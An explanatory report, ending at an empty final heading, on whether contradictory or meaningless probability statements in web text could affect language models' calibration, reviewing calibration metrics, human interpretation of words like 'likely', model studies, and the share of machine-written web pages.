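# How incoherent probability language in web text may shape language model calibration

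## What is calibration, and what makes probability language incoherent?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Users often want to know how far to trust an answer, and a model can attach a phrase such as "probably" or a figure such as "90% sure" to it. Calibration is how closely these figures match the share of answers that are true. Models learn to express likelihood from text, much of it from the web, and some web text contains probability claims that contradict each other or concern no identifiable event. Whether this text makes models' confidence less reliable is an open question.

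### Where a model's text comes from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model receives passages from a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six open models, four of which the team pretrained on 22 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant using example dialogues and rewards for good answers.

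Much of the corpus comes from web crawls, which are collections of pages copied by a program that follows links. The nonprofit Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month, and the one for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages. A Mozilla Foundation study that Common Crawl cites found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of these crawls. Common Crawl text makes up 85.3% of Dolma, an openly released corpus of three trillion tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026).

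Developers rarely use raw web crawls. The K2 Team scored 7.75 billion web documents with automatic classifiers and sorted them into five quality tiers. It also added about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text written by other models and did not check most of it for correctness.

### Calibration and how to measure it

When a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 60% chance, about 60 of them happen. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, uses this to explain how a forecast of 0.6 differs from one of 0.9 when any single event either happens or doesn't. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts and can't be checked on a single one. It also differs from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model that assigns 0.7 to every answer and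 gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong ones.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts *N* answers into *M* groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

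Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin *m*, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the fraction of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence.

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence, of which seven are correct, and ten answers at 60%, of which six are correct. The 90% bin has a gap of 0.20 and holds half the answers, so it contributes 0.10. The 60% bin has no gap, so the ECE is 0.10.

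ECE has known weaknesses, including that its value depends on how the analyst draws the bins and that a model can get a perfect score without telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the example, 13 of the 20 answers are correct, so a model that gave every answer 65% confidence would have an ECE of zero. A model that gave the first ten 70% and the rest 60% would also have an ECE of zero, although its confidence levels are more informative. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It differs slightly between the two models, at 0.2275 for the first and 0.225 for the second.

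### Three things that can be calibrated

ECE needs a confidence for each answer, and a language model offers more than one candidate.

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the next token. On a multiple-choice question, the next token may be the letter A, B, C or D, so its probability can serve as confidence in the answer. Token-level calibration means that these probabilities match how often the letters are right. This measure doesn't work for open questions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) observe in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that when a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low probability however certain the claim is, so the probability measures uncertainty about wording. Pretraining also fits the model's probabilities to the relative frequency of passages in text, so a high probability means "typical, not correct",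 as Aboulalaâ (2026) puts it in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*.

Semantic calibration avoids the paraphrase problem by sampling. An experimenter asks the model the same question many times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If the largest group holds 70% of the samples, the confidence is 70%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) used this method and found that base models were well calibrated on question answering when they answered directly. The paper explains this result as a by-product of next-token prediction. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated.

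Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports in words or numbers when asked, and it is what most users see. Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to give a percentage confidence in its own answers to addition and subtraction questions, then tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 16.4 percentage points, compared with 33.7 for token probabilities. On multiplication and division, token probabilities were closer to accuracy, with an average gap of 9.4 points compared with 19.0 for stated confidence.

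More recent comparisons are just as mixed. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice knowledge questions in African languages and measured an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities; in English the two were essentially equal. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the way the two are measured can change which looks better, even when the answers are identical. So a claim that some kind of text "harms calibration" is incomplete without specifying the kind of confidence. The worry about incoherent web pages is mainly about stated confidence, since a page full of percentages is an example of how to state them.

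### Coherence

Probabilities are coherent when they agree with one another, whatever the facts are. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) give the example of a system that assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim having support and 0.6 to it lacking support. Exactly one of these is true, so the two numbers should sum to 1. Someone who treated them as fair prices for two tickets, each paying £1 if its statement is true, would spend £1.30 and collect £1, losing 30p either way. Formally, a set of answers is coherent when a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes could have produced all of them.

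Forecasts can easily be coherent but badly calibrated. If a forecaster gives rain a 90% chance and dry weather a 10% chance every day, the forecasts are coherent in that the two probabilities sum to 100%. But if it rains on only three days in ten, they are badly calibrated.

Less obviously, a predictor can be calibrated on each question and still be incoherent. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, constructs a case with an event that happens half the time. Asked whether the event will happen, the predictor answers 100% or 0% and is always right. Asked whether it will *not* happen, the predictor always answers 50%, which is also calibrated because the event fails to happen half the time. The two answers sum to either 150% or 50% each time, whereas coherent answers would sum to 100%.

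Kato proves that if the answers to every question are calibrated, their averages must be coherent, though the individual answers need not be. Li and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities and whose developer describes it as calibrated, on 160 items with three mutually exclusive labels each. When they asked about each label separately, Jev's probabilities for an item summed to 1.14 on average. They should sum to 1, so Jev's answers on those items cannot all be calibrated.

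A reader can often catch incoherence in web text with arithmetic alone, but has to know what happened to check calibration. The definitions alone don't imply that incoherent pages produce miscalibrated models, so anyone who thinks they do has to supply a mechanism.

### Kinds of incoherent probability language

Text contains incoherent probability language when its probability claims contradict each other, break the rules of probability, or don't refer to a definite event. All the examples in the table are invented.

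| Type | Invented example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within a page | "There is a 70% chance that the bridge opens by June." Further down: "The chance that it opens later or not at all is 60%." | The two chances should total 100% and total 130%. |
| Contradiction between pages | Two pages credit the same model on the same day: "Rovers to win: 62%" and "Rovers to win: 31%". | One forecast cannot have both values. |
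| Total above 100% | "Who will lift the cup? Rovers 50%, United 40%, City 35%." | Only one team can win, and the figures add up to 125%. |
| Percentage with no definite event | "Your week has an 85% probability of momentum." | No outcome would show the figure to be right or wrong. |
| Template with arbitrary numbers | "Chance of snow in Ashby on 4 May: 47%." On the next page: "Chance of snow in Oakby on 4 May: 12%." | A script drew the numbers at random. |

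Some of these are harder to identify than they look. Totals above 100% can have harmless causes, such as rounding, or bookmakers' odds, which include a profit margin and so add up to more than 100% when converted to percentages. On definite events, Höltgen notes that even a forecast of "rain" depends on a decision about how much rain counts and over what area. Weather services make that decision, but nobody has made one for "momentum", so the 85% can't be calibrated or miscalibrated.

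The template is a harder case because its two pages need not contradict each other. Two towns may well have different chances of snow, and either page would look fine alone. But the script draws its numbers at random. On Höltgen's account, a probability is the output of a prediction method, which selects some facts about a situation and turns them into a forecast, and a random draw uses no facts about Ashby. The evidence for this is usually in near-duplicates, pages that share most of their wording but have different numbers. If the script runs twice for the same town and date, the two pages will probably contradict each other.

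Sources can honestly disagree about a probability without any of them being incoherent. Höltgen discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, presumably from data on women with the same genetic mutation. Doctors who grouped patients differently could have reached another number without making a mistake. *On Individual Risk* (2014) shows that forecasters can disagree every day and all be calibrated. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always gives 50% is calibrated, and so is one who gives 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one. A web archive of their forecasts would contain a contradiction for every date. Different numbers on two pages are therefore very little evidence of incoherence unless the pages share a source, so both pages in the table's between-pages example credit the same model on the same day.

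Ordinary vagueness isn't incoherence either. Studies reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) found that people use "possible" for anything from 17% to 89%. People also round, so a page that gives "about 30%" in one place and "one in three" in another is not contradicting itself.

### From the page to the model's confidence

The hypothesis that such pages damage calibration is really a chain of five claims:

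1. Pages with incoherent probability language exist on the web in meaningful numbers.
2. Enough of them survive the filtering and removal of duplicates that developers apply to a crawl.
3. Pretraining on them changes the model, and does not simply average them away as noise.
4. The change reaches the confidence the model states about its own answers, beyond its ability to continue similar pages.
5. The effect outlasts post-training.

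The hypothesis holds only if every claim does, and evidence for one claim gives little support to the next. There is already a serious argument against the third claim in the K2 Team's defense of its use of unchecked synthetic text. The team argues that a document with a wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens, so the few bad ones amount to ordinary noise. This seems more convincing for scattered errors than for a template that repeats its nonsense across thousands of pages that differ mainly in their percentages.

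*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which also bears on the second and third claims, compared pretraining on filtered datasets with pretraining on the unfiltered Common Crawl pool they came from. With a large enough model and enough training steps, the unfiltered pool led to better next-token predictions. Developers who act on that result will let more junk into their training data, though it also suggests that the junk does limited harm. But the comparison measured text prediction, so it could miss a decline in the accuracy of stated confidence.

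No known experiment has compared the calibration of otherwise identical models trained with and without incoherent probability pages. Published model reports help little, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the documentation of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The nearest work is *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026). For each test case, it retrieves ten training samples related to the question and answer and ten related to the wording of the confidence statement, then estimates which group had more influence on the model's stated confidence. This method can connect stated confidence to particular kinds of training text, but it does not show what would happen if that text were absent.

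## How consistently do people and models use words such as "likely"?

Even a corpus written entirely by people would contain a good deal of inconsistent probability language, because people disagree about what phrases such as "likely" or "almost certain" mean. Machine-generated nonsense adds to the inconsistency. Psychologists have measured the disagreement among people for decades, mostly by asking them to put numbers on these phrases, which are called verbal probabilities. Several groups have since given language models the same task.

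### Kent's scale for intelligence analysts

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". The head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which was much higher than the planners had assumed. He then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80% (Kent, *Words of Estimative Probability*, 1964).

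Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a scale to prevent this. Their first version started from 11 phrases and attached odds to each, which made finer distinctions than the evidence could support. The second started from five ranges of odds and gave each a name: "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). The scale is slightly inconsistent. "Probable" and "probably not" add up to 105% rather than 100%, and Kent lists "unlikely" as a synonym of "probably not" but explains it as a one-in-four chance.

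Some colleagues laughed at Kent's idea of a fixed vocabulary, others opposed it, and he gave up on it. In a later study, 23 NATO officers assigned numerical probabilities to sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia". The officers knew Kent's scale but weren't using it, according to the handbook that published their answers (quoted in *Perception of Probability Words*, a web page about a more recent survey).

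### How far people agree

Group averages are much more stable than Kent's board would suggest. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected the average meanings of 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, physicians, science writers and others. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between studies. They also found that adding "very", or a negation such as "un-", roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points from certainty, then "very likely" should be 15 points from certainty, at 85%, and "unlikely" 15 points from impossibility, at 15%. A review of health studies, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, found an average of 84% for "very likely".

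An average doesn't show how vague a word is for one person or how much people differ. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) measured both in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*. They described each person's understanding of a term with a membership function, which gives every probability a value from 0 (the term doesn't fit at all) to 1 (it fits completely). For one person, "likely" might have a value of 1 at 75%, 0.4 at 55% and 0 at 30%. Participants saw probabilities as areas on spinners and judged which of two spinners a term described better, and by how much. The functions differed a lot between people but were stable for each person. They also predicted the same people's judgments in a second task, where they chose which of two terms better described a given spinner.

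Recent surveys give a better idea of how much people's interpretations of these words vary. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, describes an online quiz with more than 5,000 participants, and Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculates the statistics for 5,174 of them. The participants were mostly native English speakers from Britain and North America, and many were highly educated. The table also includes a survey of 123 people, mainly undergraduates, from *Perception of Probability Words*.

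| Phrase | Range on the scale of Kent | Median and middle 50% in *Perception of Probability Words* | Median and middle 80% in Thimons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95% (90–98%) | 95% (90–99%) |
| Likely | 63–87% | 70% (65–75%) | 75% (60–85%) |
| Probable | 63–87% | 70% (60–75%) | 75% (60–85%) |
| Realistic possibility | – | – | 60% (25–80%) |
| About even | 40–60% | 50% (50–50%) | 50% (50–50%) |
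| Might happen | no odds | – | 40% (15–60%) |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20% (10–30%) | 20% (5–30%) |
| Improbable | 20–40% | 10% (5–22.5%) | 10% (1–30%) |
| Almost no chance | – | 2% (1–5%) | 2% (1–10%) |

The medians barely differ between the two surveys, and most are close to Kent's figures from half a century earlier. Individual answers vary more. Some participants even changed their minds about which of two phrases was stronger when Kucharski showed them the same pair again in reverse order.

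People's answers in the quiz varied less than random percentages would. If a script printed percentages drawn evenly from 0 to 100, their standard deviation, a measure of spread, would be about 29 points. In the quiz, it was 10.3 points for "likely", 11.3 for "unlikely" and 20.5 for "realistic possibility", the most disputed phrase. For most of these words, people's answers cluster around a shared value, which would not happen on a page that paired "very likely" with random numbers.

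### "Possible", "unlikely" and the effect of context

Mosteller and Youtz found one clear exception to the stable averages, the word "possible". One cluster of answers was near zero and another was near 50%. Kent had already described two uses of the word. In the first, which Kent wanted analysts to adopt, "possible" means only that something is neither certain nor impossible, and implies no odds. In the second, common in speech, it means a fairly low chance. This may explain the two clusters, since a reader with the first meaning in mind might well choose 50% when pressed for a number, and one with the second would choose a much lower number. Because the answers split this way, the average for "possible" in the Mosteller and Youtz data, 37%, reflects how few readers understand the word. Adding an adjective doesn't necessarily help. The official UK definition of "realistic possibility" is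 40–50%, but half of the quiz participants put it at 60% or more.

People also interpret negative words less consistently than positive ones. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked 924 people what four phrases were intended to mean in US intelligence reports. The standard deviation of the answers was 20.7 points for "unlikely" and 13.0 for "likely", with almost the same difference between "very unlikely" and "very likely". The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that "likely" directs attention to reasons why something would happen, whereas "unlikely" points vaguely to its not happening. The other is that people notice events more than non-events, so they get less practice at matching "unlikely" to outcomes.

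The effect doesn't appear everywhere. For example, the spreads in Kucharski's quiz are nearly equal. Some of the apparent disagreement about negative phrases may also come from misreading. In *CAPphrase*, Kucharski removes extreme outliers before analysis because they may reflect mistakes such as reading "highly unlikely" as "highly likely".

Context also changes the numbers people assign to these words. "Unlikely" averaged 22% when Wintle and colleagues asked about the word alone and 29% when it appeared in sentences from intelligence reports. They compare this with an earlier study that used sentences from climate reports, in which "unlikely" averaged 44%, only ten points below "likely". This may be partly due to the official climate scale, which has overlapping categories and confuses readers. Mosteller and Youtz reviewed studies that found mild context effects, so the climate result is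 probably an extreme case.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the research, lists the reader's idea of the base rate, meaning how often such events happen anyway, as a partial explanation for these effects. A forecast that snow is "likely" may suggest a higher chance in January than in May, because readers combine the forecaster's word with what they already expect. Those expectations also differ from person to person. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked 25 to 30 people how likely each of 210 conclusions was, given a premise, and got varied answers.

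Numbers reduce the disagreement much more when they appear next to the phrase. Wintle and colleagues asked participants for the lowest and highest probability each phrase could stand for, and compared this range with the official one. If a participant gave 1–15% for "very unlikely" and the official range was 5–20%, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they covered together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% when the official range followed the phrase in brackets. It was only about 40% when readers had to click on a link or hover over the phrase to see the range, which fewer than half of them did.

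Much the same could apply to training text, because a sentence that pairs a phrase with a number gives direct evidence of what the phrase means, and most sentences with "likely" do not. If so, a page that pairs words and numbers at random could distort what a model learns about the words' meanings more than a page with only words or only numbers.

### Do models share the human scale?

Early language models handled these words poorly. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) gave GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, a description of a man taking a picture, followed by either "It is certain that a man takes a picture" or the same sentence with "unlikely". Over many such pairs, GPT-2 assigned the higher probability to the correct version 45.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored 89.5%. In *An Evaluation of Estimative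 Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) found that the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to 12 of 17 phrases still differed from people's, but the differences were no longer large. GPT-4's median was 15 points away from the human median for "likely" and 10 points away for "unlikely", and the two medians matched for "about even" and "almost certain".

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models, from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times what probability, from 0 to 100, each of 11 expressions stood for. Their human benchmark was the 1990 synthesis by Mosteller and Youtz.

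On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people do. They also agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was at "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models also disagreed most with one another on this word. Some large models gave steady answers for "possible" when asked only for a number, but their answers varied much more when they also had to explain the number, as if they were switching between the word's meanings. The test was too small to establish that the models' answers have two peaks, as people's do.

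Apart from the three fixed points, the models generally gave higher numbers than people did, for both positive and negative words. The gap seemed slightly larger for negative words, by 2.1 points on average, but the evidence for this difference is borderline (p = 0.05 on one test and 0.067 on another), and the difference was not significant when the models gave explanations. Petridis and colleagues treat it as only suggestive.

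Antonyms are another way to look at the shift. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their numbers would add up to 100. The antonym gap is the difference between the actual sum and 100, where $\mu(w)$ is the average number for a word and $\bar{w}$ is its opposite:

$$D(w,\bar{w}) = \mu(w) + \mu(\bar{w}) - 100$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to the average answers in Kucharski's quiz, as calculated by Thimons.

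| Pair | Models in Petridis and colleagues | People, 1990 benchmark | People, 2026 quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible / certain | −0.1 | −2 | – |
| Very unlikely / very likely | −4.3 | −7 | – |
| Improbable / probable | −8.8 | −16 | −15.2 |
| Unlikely / likely | −4.3 | −15 | −8.4 |

The human gap follows from the halving rule. With "likely" at 70% and "unlikely" at 15%, the sum is 85% and the gap is −15 points, as in the benchmark. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found the same asymmetry in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*: most positive expressions are closer to 50% than their negative counterparts. This asymmetry makes ordinary speech slightly incoherent. Someone who calls rain "likely" and dry weather "unlikely" means the same thing by both, but a listener who took the words at their average values would infer a 70% chance of rain from the first and 85% from the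 second.

The models' pairs come closer to 100. This is largely the upward shift again rather than an improvement on human usage, since raising both numbers raises their sum. For "unlikely" and "likely", the difference between −4.3 and −15 amounts to an average shift of about five points per word.

How much of this is peculiar to models depends on the benchmark. The gap for "unlikely" and "likely" was only −8.4 in the 2026 quiz and −3 when Wintle and colleagues asked about the words without context, so the models are well within the range of recent human samples. For "improbable" and "probable", the quiz gives almost the same gap as the 1990 benchmark, and the models do seem to differ from people on this pair. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that human usage may have changed since the studies behind their benchmark. They also asked their question in only one wording, and others might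 produce a different shift.

### From number to word and back

A model could give sensible numbers for words and still choose the wrong words for numbers. To test both directions, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that described it as a probability. In a separate query, they asked the model what number its phrase stood for. A model that turned 43 into "about even", and "about even" back into 50, would have an error of 7. Each model did this 150 times.

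A model that always returned 50, whatever the number, would have an average error of 25. The error can't reach zero if a model returns only *k* different numbers. If those numbers are evenly spaced, each covers a range 100/*k* wide, and the average distance from the middle of that range is a quarter of its width, or 25/*k*. GPT-5.5 returned 15 different numbers, so its best possible error was 1.7. Its actual error was 4.5, the lowest of all the models.

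Twelve of the 19 models had errors below 10. Qwen-14B, GPT-5.4 nano, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B had errors between 26 and 28, worse than if they had always answered 50. To test whether each model's answers were related to the numbers it was given, Petridis and colleagues shuffled the answers 5,000 times and compared the errors. Mistral-7B's real answers were not distinguishable from shuffled ones, and Llama 3 8B's were borderline. Qwen-14B's and GPT-5.4 nano's answers were inaccurate but clearly not random.

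Larger models seem to have much lower error. The error was 4.6 for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano. For the two Gemma 4 models, it was 7.6 for the larger and 20.7 for the smaller.

Petridis and colleagues also asked the models to explain their numbers, which made most models' answers more consistent but no closer to people's answers or to one another's. Some failures had little to do with word meanings. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes answered 50 for "impossible", and once reversed the scale and answered 90. GPT-OSS-20B once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often the text of the question would occur in ordinary writing.

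### When a model disagrees with the speaker

These tests present words on their own, but in real text the words are attached to claims, which a model may or may not believe. *Perceptions of linguistic uncertainty by language models and humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) studied this situation. According to Petridis and colleagues' summary, models gave broadly human-like numbers, but they gave the same expression a higher number when they believed the statement than when they didn't.

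Suppose one person says that Canberra is "probably" the capital of Australia and another says the same of Sydney. Even a reader who knows the right answer should take both speakers to mean the same probability. A model with this bias would take the first speaker to mean a higher one. People do this too, much as they let base rates influence how they interpret a forecast, but the effect was substantially larger in models.

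This is more worrying for model confidence than a shift of a few points in the probability a word conveys. It suggests that models have trouble separating what a speaker claims to know from what is true, and speakers who express confidence in web text are often wrong.

### Has incoherent text damaged these meanings?

Petridis and colleagues attribute the human-like word scale to how probability language is distributed in pretraining data. If they are right, this is evidence against the strongest version of the worry about incoherent pages, because any incoherence in the web text collected to train these models did not stop them from learning the order of "unlikely", "likely" and "almost certain".

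Limited capacity seems to explain the small models' failures better than bad text does. Models in the same family probably learn from similar data, so bad text should have made the large models struggle too. However, developers don't always train every size on the same text.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The commercial models in the study had all been through post-training, which could have corrected distortions in how they use probability words. Kent's scale, the climate scale and several surveys are also on the web, so a model could have memorized the answers. We couldn't detect a small distortion without a matching model trained on cleaner text. The upward shift could be such a distortion, but there is no evidence that incoherent pages caused it. Many of these pages, like the snow template in the previous section, also contain percentages but no probability words, so they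 might distort the numbers a model states about its answers without changing what it means by "likely".

A model can also give these words their usual meanings but use them inaccurately. Suppose a model uses "almost certain" to mean 95%, as most people do, and describes each of 100 answers that way. If 70 are correct, its stated confidence is 25 points too high, but it could still get full marks on the word-to-number and round-trip tests.

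Tang and colleagues came closer to testing actual use. In one question, they gave GPT-4 a list of 20 measured heights, 12 of them below 99, and asked which phrase, from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not", best described how likely the next height was to be below 99. Over many such questions, GPT-4 did better than chance but was far from consistent. Newer models probably do better. The question also contained all the evidence, whereas a model has no such list to count from when it says how sure it is of its own answer.

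## What probability language does the web contain, and how much text is machine-made?

Pages with incoherent probability language can't have much effect on models unless the web contains a fair number of them. Researchers have indirectly studied how common these pages are, by counting the phrases people use for certainty and doubt and by estimating how much web text comes from language models.

### Certainty and doubt on question-and-answer sites

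In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted phrases that express certainty or doubt in text from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, within the Pile, a public pretraining corpus. By these counts, the people asking questions sounded more certain than the people answering them. Seven phrases that express certainty, which linguists call boosters, occurred 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. Five hedges, which express doubt, occurred 222 times per million words in questions and 436 times in answers.

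The breakdown by phrase gives a different picture of the boosters. The table leaves out three rare ones.

| Phrase | Per million words in questions | Per million words in answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| "I'm sure" | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| "I am sure" | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| "It must be" | 7.8 | 14.3 |
| **All seven boosters** | 279.6 | 103.7 |
| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| "It should be" | 34.3 | 68.2 |
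| "It might be" | 10.3 | 33.6 |
| "It could be" | 12.3 | 28.3 |
| "Maybe it's" | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| **All five hedges** | 222.3 | 436.2 |

"I know" accounts for the whole difference in booster use between questions and answers. The other six boosters together occur about 35 times per million words in both. "I'm sure" is only slightly more common in questions, and "It must be" is almost twice as common in answers. Many uses of "I know" in questions are probably like "I know how to sort a list, but...", which has nothing to do with how sure the writer is of an answer. The pattern for hedges is more consistent, since four of the five are roughly two or three times as common in answers.

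Zhou and colleagues also read samples of these phrases in context. In 34 of 100 uses of "I'm sure" in questions, the writer admitted ignorance or signaled that they belonged to the group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". In another 22, the writer narrowed down a problem by ruling something out. Of 100 uses of "I think" in answers, 25 were polite instructions or corrections, such as "I think you meant to write...". In many of these cases the writer probably had little doubt.

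Writers use "100%" even less literally. Zhou and colleagues excluded uses in computer code, then read 50 examples from questions and 50 from answers. Writers negated "100%" in 44 of the 100 examples, and in half of those they were admitting uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure". They expressed complete certainty in only three examples.

All of this is coherent. Readers understand "I'm not 100% sure", but a program that counted every "100%" as a claim of certainty would have been right only three times in that sample.

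In the first million documents they queried from the Pile, Zhou and colleagues found that percentages clustered at multiples of 5 and 10, with especially large peaks at 50%, 95% and 100%. Rounding explains some of the peaks, but others come from phrases that have little to do with the chance of an event, such as "100% organic" and the "95% confidence interval" of scientific papers.

### Did these habits affect early models?

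Zhou and colleagues made these counts to explain why GPT-3 answered trivia questions more accurately after expressions of doubt than after expressions of certainty. They followed each question with one of 50 openings for the answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's". Across four sets of questions, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after openings that expressed doubt and 40% of the time after openings that expressed certainty. When the opening included a numerical confidence level, GPT-3 was usually most accurate if the stated confidence was between 70% and 90%. In 21 of 28 comparisons, it gave the right answer a lower probability after "100%" than after "90%".

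Their explanation is that GPT-3 had picked up human habits. On this account, confident phrases are poor cues for a correct answer if they are more common in questions than in answers, and "100%" is a poor cue if writers often negate it and rarely use it to state certainty. The breakdown above weakens but doesn't refute the explanation for confident phrases. Most of the drop in accuracy came from openings with verbs that presuppose the truth of what follows, such as "We know it's" and "We realize it's", and "I know" is the only booster that is much more common in questions.

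The evidence is correlational, since Zhou and colleagues did not train a model on text with these phrases removed. The effect also shrank in better models. On one of the question sets, the gap between hedges and boosters was 7.6 percentage points for the largest GPT-3 model and 2.9 for GPT-4, and current models are several generations newer. The experiment also tested how a model responds to a confident phrase that someone else wrote into its answer, which isn't the same as the model's own stated confidence.

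### Differences between kinds of text

Probability language differs between news, fiction and online discussion. Ulmer and colleagues searched 10,000 news articles, 50,000 Reddit comments, 1,000 scientific papers and 500 books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books. The number 100 was exceptionally common in the news articles, often in quotations from people expressing absolute certainty. On Stack Exchange, 100 is used in almost the opposite way. In books and Reddit comments, 50 was much more common than in scientific papers.

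They also counted epistemic markers, the words and phrases that signal how sure a writer is. They used a very broad list that includes "will", "must" and "fact" as signs of certainty, so "the train will leave at noon" counts as a confident claim. The results are therefore better evidence of a text's general tone than of how often it states a probability.

For a rough picture of post-training data, Ulmer and colleagues applied the same list to 10,000 examples from each of four public collections of instructions and responses. Markers of certainty outnumbered markers of doubt in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. Most markers were neutral or ambiguous in every collection except Aya, so the lean toward certainty may depend on how one classifies words such as "can".

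To see whether models share these habits, Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models questions from a range of academic subjects and compared the markers in their answers with those in the four corpora. They used Kendall's τ, which measures how far two rankings agree. For every pair of markers, one checks whether the more common marker in the corpus is also the more common one in the models' answers. If *C* pairs have the same order in both and *D* pairs have opposite orders, then, ignoring ties,

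$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The values for markers were between 0.33 and 0.53, so about 67% to 77% of pairs were in the same order. For percentages, the values ranged from 0.06, barely better than chance, to 0.47.

This is weak evidence that models copy the probability language of their training text. Ulmer and colleagues say they don't know whether any of the models trained on these corpora. Much of the correlation could also arise because "will" is more common than "purportedly" in almost any English text, so a model that learned English from completely different sources would show a positive τ too.

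### How much of the web comes from language models?

All of these corpora consist mainly of human writing, but machine-made text is a growing share of the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of the pages they considered in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

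The analysis covered 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls. Each page had at least 500 characters of main text, excluding menus and other standard elements. Of the pages in the crawls, 58% met this condition.

The share varies a lot between kinds of sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is higher for domains with many links from other well-linked domains. The top tier contains about 900 domains, including Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The bottom tier contains 90% of all domains, mostly those of small businesses, local organizations and individuals.

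| Pages in August 2026 | Share with text that a model wrote or edited |
|---|---|
| All qualifying pages | about 24% |
| Most central domains | 11.6% |
| Least central domains | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

The two least central tiers hold about 70% of the qualifying pages and account for 79% of the growth since December 2021.

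### Correcting for detector mistakes

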